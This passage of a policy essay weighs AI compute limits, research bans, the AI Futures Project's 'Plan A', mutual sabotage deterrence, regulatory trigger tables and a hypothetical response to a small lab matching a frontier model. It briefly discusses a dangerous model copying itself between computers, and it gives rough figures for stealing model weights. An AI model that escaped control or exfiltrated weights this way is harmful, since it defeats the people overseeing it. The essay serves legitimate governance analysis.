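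- distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to stay below the training limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify each restricted project as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled projects under supervision, but nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted.

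To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and track where they are employed. They would also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. Each country would set up a secure channel for researchers who discover something dangerous by accident.

Whether this is practical depends on how many people it has to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Interviewing each of the 5,000 once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day, which a small agency could manage. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take 280 a day. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that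 an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The interviews would therefore work better against gradual improvement of current methods than against a surprise from outside the field. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers will be much less effective if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

The restrictions would also limit free inquiry. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, under which information about weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could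 rule.

A ban on sharing knowledge could also make AI riskier. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one person called for penalties for researchers who spread new learning methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

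Research restrictions may also be unnecessary in some cases. Forethought's analysis suggests that a cap on training runs would slow efficiency gains by itself. A reporting rule doesn't need a research ban, because it can work while the technology improves. But a prohibition meant to last for decades almost certainly needs one, because even at a threefold yearly gain, a developer would need only 1/81 as much compute for the same result after four years.

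Governments could adopt the least intrusive parts now. A confidential channel for reporting accidental discoveries would restrict nobody, and researchers might well use it if they kept the credit for their work. Governments could also pay people to work on something else, as some did in 1994 when they set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Scientists sometimes restrain themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

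### Plan A

Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is almost the opposite. The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both audit. After a pause, they would let AI improve up to a shared ceiling, which they would raise together. Most of the improvement would come from more compute, because regulators would hold back new algorithms. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would keep AI at the level of the best human experts for several years and use it to work on safety, according to Astral Codex Ten.

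Developers would have to publish nearly all their research, keeping only the model weights, some training data and a few other details secret. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the same group, this would let outside experts criticise each developer's safety claims. It would also remove much of the reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would see them at once.

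The drawback is that hidden projects would see them too. The supplement gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak: 67% if developers publish their research, 47% if researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and 14% if they can't leave or contact anyone outside. The paper still favors publication because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than hidden projects.

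Publication might not slow research much, because academics publish for recognition and the first company to use a method still has a head start. One author has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Another commenter doubts that an overstretched agency could achieve this, and expects regulation to cut the pace of algorithmic progress by at most half. If compute needs would otherwise fall tenfold a year, halving the pace would make them fall about 3.2-fold a year, and a hundredfold gap would last four years instead of two.

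The weights might also be less secure than the plan suggests. Data could leave the research sites at only about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model, about the size of today's top open-weight models, in about 12 days. Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but that would require a model hundreds of times larger, or a thief who could use only a small part of the connection.

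The most serious objection is that the stock of chips would keep growing, so if the agreement broke down, AI could improve itself much faster than it could today. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times more compute makes self-improvement five times faster, and finds that a change that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

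The AI Futures Project recognises this danger and would make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of the Chinese military, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose their data centres. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

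Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation or destroying the data centres could be too long, because the violator might already have a superintelligence or have copied its models elsewhere. The other side would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded as agreed, China would lose its own data centres too, and eventually its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of its economy. A president who took office years after the agreement might refuse to accept those losses.

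Davidson would instead stop the growth of hardware first and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily and the resulting AI may be harder to understand. But governments could change their minds later and build more chips, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that an economy had come to depend on. That gives any government that is unsure which plan is safer a good reason to prefer this one.

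According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A's supporters give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

### A sudden efficient method under both plans

If someone discovered a training method that was a thousand times more efficient, a capability that once took 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24. The consequences would depend on who discovered the method.

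| Who finds the method | Under the draft treaty | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a monitored data centre | Inspectors see an unapproved method and stop the run | Everyone sees the method; regulators can forbid its use in declared data centres |
| A university group with a few chips | Research and publication are illegal, but inspectors may not notice in time | Publication spreads it around the world |
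| A hidden state project | It may overtake everyone, because open development has stopped | It faces competitors with far more compute, but they don't know the method |

The draft treaty is better at preventing the discovery, and it would leave less hardware for anyone to use afterwards. Plan A offers better protection against a hidden project that makes ordinary progress. Both plans would have a reasonable chance of containing a new method that worked only in large runs, because inspectors control the large data centres. If the method worked on a few dozen chips and became public, neither plan would be likely to contain it, and Plan A would do worse because whoever broke the agreement could run the method on far more compute than under the treaty.

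One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested dismantling the chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild and so would give the most time if an agreement collapsed. One Plan A author replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter more, because nobody else would be making progress.

### Memory limits

The draft treaty limits unregistered clusters by their computing speed. Barnett mentions a memory limit as a possible answer to distributed training, and Rahman's study recommends one. In the most common methods of distributed training, each site holds a complete copy of the model. Adding sites speeds up the run, but the model still has to fit in each site's memory. Developers can split a model between sites, but the sites must then exchange much more data, which slows training.

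Sixteen H100s have enough memory to train a model with about 80 billion parameters. A limit of 320 gigabytes, the memory of four H100s, would reduce this to 20 billion. It would also make the largest open-weight models harder to run without registering. Even at 4 bits per parameter, 320 gigabytes holds only 640 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

Software can move part of a model into a server's ordinary memory, which is cheap and plentiful, but this makes training much slower. A memory limit would also do little to restrict a method that needs only a small model. Byrnes thinks a human brain stores no more than 100 gigabytes.

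### Sabotage as a deterrent

If another state ignores a limit, governments might threaten to sabotage its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already exists and could keep the peace. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate its rivals with AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it succeeded.

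Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying, then secret sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or corrupting a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They want states to make this ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities.

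The threat works best against a large and visible data centre. The few hundred chips needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in an ordinary building. An attacker might not find them, and even if it did, the owner could start again elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists and other rogue actors are harder to deter. They would keep AI chips away from such groups, but a very efficient method would defeat that policy too.

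Sabotage could also start a larger conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if a state's leaders already believe that others will attack their project. If they don't, they will go ahead, and the others must either attack or back down. The paper finds that both this and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but it can't determine which is worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that others doubt mutual sabotage would work at all. More efficient training would add to the danger because it allows smaller projects, which leave weaker evidence, so a government would be more likely to attack the wrong building.

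The draft treaty tries to reduce these risks by allowing force only after sanctions and other pressure have failed, except in emergencies. A state that attacked a forbidden project would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

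Fast inspections are a better first response to suspicion. Under the treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the council would decide by consensus and at first have only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote against it, and a treaty on AI would need a similar rule.

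### Indicators and decision rules

Barnett is right that the decisive sign may never come, but governments can watch for weaker signs and agree beforehand how to respond. The thresholds below are the author's suggestions.

| Indicator | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | It falls faster than the law assumes in two half-yearly measurements in a row | Lower the limit immediately |
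| Price of 16 H100-equivalents | It drops below $100,000 | Lower the limit for unregistered clusters and add one on memory |
| Unexplained result from a small developer | It used a tenth of the compute of comparable new models | Ask for its records and test the model within a week |
| Dangerous capability in a closed model | The model passes an agreed test | Expect an open-weight equivalent within four months and start preparing defences |
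| Training methods invented by AI | They beat the best human methods in a controlled test | Halve the time allowed for every planned response |

A regulator needs to measure the first indicator itself, because developers publish little about their compute. The draft treaty would give this job to its technical body, which would test models trained below the limit to see whether the limit was still low enough. The body would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable.

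At the recent rate of improvement, the price in the second row would fall to $100,000 around 2029. If that happened two years early, the regulator should ask the manufacturers what had changed and who was buying the chips.

The threshold for small developers is tenfold because smaller differences are common. For example, GPT-5's fivefold advantage over Grok 4 was not an emergency. A tenfold threshold would still produce false alarms, so the first response should be private and require few resources.

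### Emergency powers

A regulator can't respond within a week if it first needs a new law. Legislatures should give it a few narrow powers in advance:

- to demand training records and code within 48 hours
- to pause a training run or the release of a model for up to 30 days
- to lower a compute limit temporarily
- to make cloud providers suspend a customer

A court should be able to review every order quickly, and each should expire unless the legislature renews it. Otherwise a government could use these orders to punish companies it disliked. The regulator would also need engineers who can read the records, and enough compute to repeat an experiment.

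The draft treaty would similarly require a state suspected of a violation to reply within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. Five days seems fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but it would be too slow for the breakdown of Plan A that Davidson describes.

A power to stop researchers from publishing would be harder to justify, and it would be useless once a paper was online. The regulator could instead ask for a short delay while it checked the result, and offer to pay for any losses the delay caused.

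### Defences that work whoever builds the system

Some defences help regardless of why a compute limit failed. Against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for dangerous sequences. Health agencies can test wastewater for unusual pathogens, and governments can stockpile protective masks and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Against cyberattacks, the operators of hospitals, power grids and other essential services can use the best available AI models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. These measures would be useful even if the limit held, because pandemics also occur naturally and people already attack computers without AI.

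Defences would give only partial protection. *AI 2040* recommends substantial defences against biological weapons but strongly prefers preventing the attacks, because these weapons strongly favour the attacker. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a dangerous period before that work is finished, when AI can already attack them. Governments can shorten that period by giving defenders early access to new models.

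Scher and colleagues also expect that a superintelligence could invent weapons nobody has prepared for. If a dangerous model could copy itself between computers, the remaining options would be drastic. One option, examined in a RAND report that Barnett cites, is to destroy electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, but some data centres are shielded against these pulses.

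### If a small laboratory matches a frontier model

The following case and the response to it are hypothetical. A 40-person laboratory announces a model that matches the best one on the market, which came out three months earlier. The leading company trained its model with 10^26 FLOP, while the laboratory says it used 10^24. That would take 325 H100s, worth about $10 million, running for 90 days. A run that size is below both the EU's and California's thresholds, so the regulator learns about it from the news.

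Ordinary progress can't explain the difference. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.3 in three months. If it falls tenfold a year, the three-month factor is 1.8. The laboratory may have started from an open-weight model without counting the compute used to train it, or distilled a stronger model. The test questions may have leaked into its training data. The laboratory may also have found a much better method.

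**In the first week**, the regulator asks the laboratory to hand over its records and code, and not to release the weights or publish the method for 30 days. If the laboratory refuses, the regulator orders it to comply. Government scientists test the model on secret questions, including ones about weapons and cyberattacks. They also train small models with the old and new methods to see whether the gain is real and whether it grows with scale. A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes less than a day on 325 H100s. Security staff guard the laboratory against theft, and the regulator privately informs allied governments and any treaty partners.

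**In the first month**, the government repeats the full training run, which takes nine days on 3,250 H100s. If the laboratory miscounted or the tests were flawed, the regulator says so publicly and lifts its orders. If the method is real, the most urgent danger comes from the largest companies, because a run of 10^26 FLOP using the method could match one that would take 10^28 without it, if the gain holds at that scale. The regulator should temporarily forbid large runs that use the method. Meanwhile, cloud providers check who is renting a few hundred chips or more, and operators of essential services get access to the model so they can repair their software.

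**In the first year**, governments should assume that the method will spread, whatever they do to protect it. If the compute needed falls by another factor of three to ten, 16 H100s could reproduce the model in 6 to 20 months. A compute limit would then no longer keep this capability from small groups, though it might still keep them from more dangerous capabilities that need larger runs. The legislature has to decide whether to lower the limit to guard against those capabilities. Lowering it a hundredfold would restore the old margin, but it would also move a ban at 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, and inspectors would start to catch hobbyists. If lawmakers won't accept that, they should move part of the inspection budget to biosecurity and software repair.
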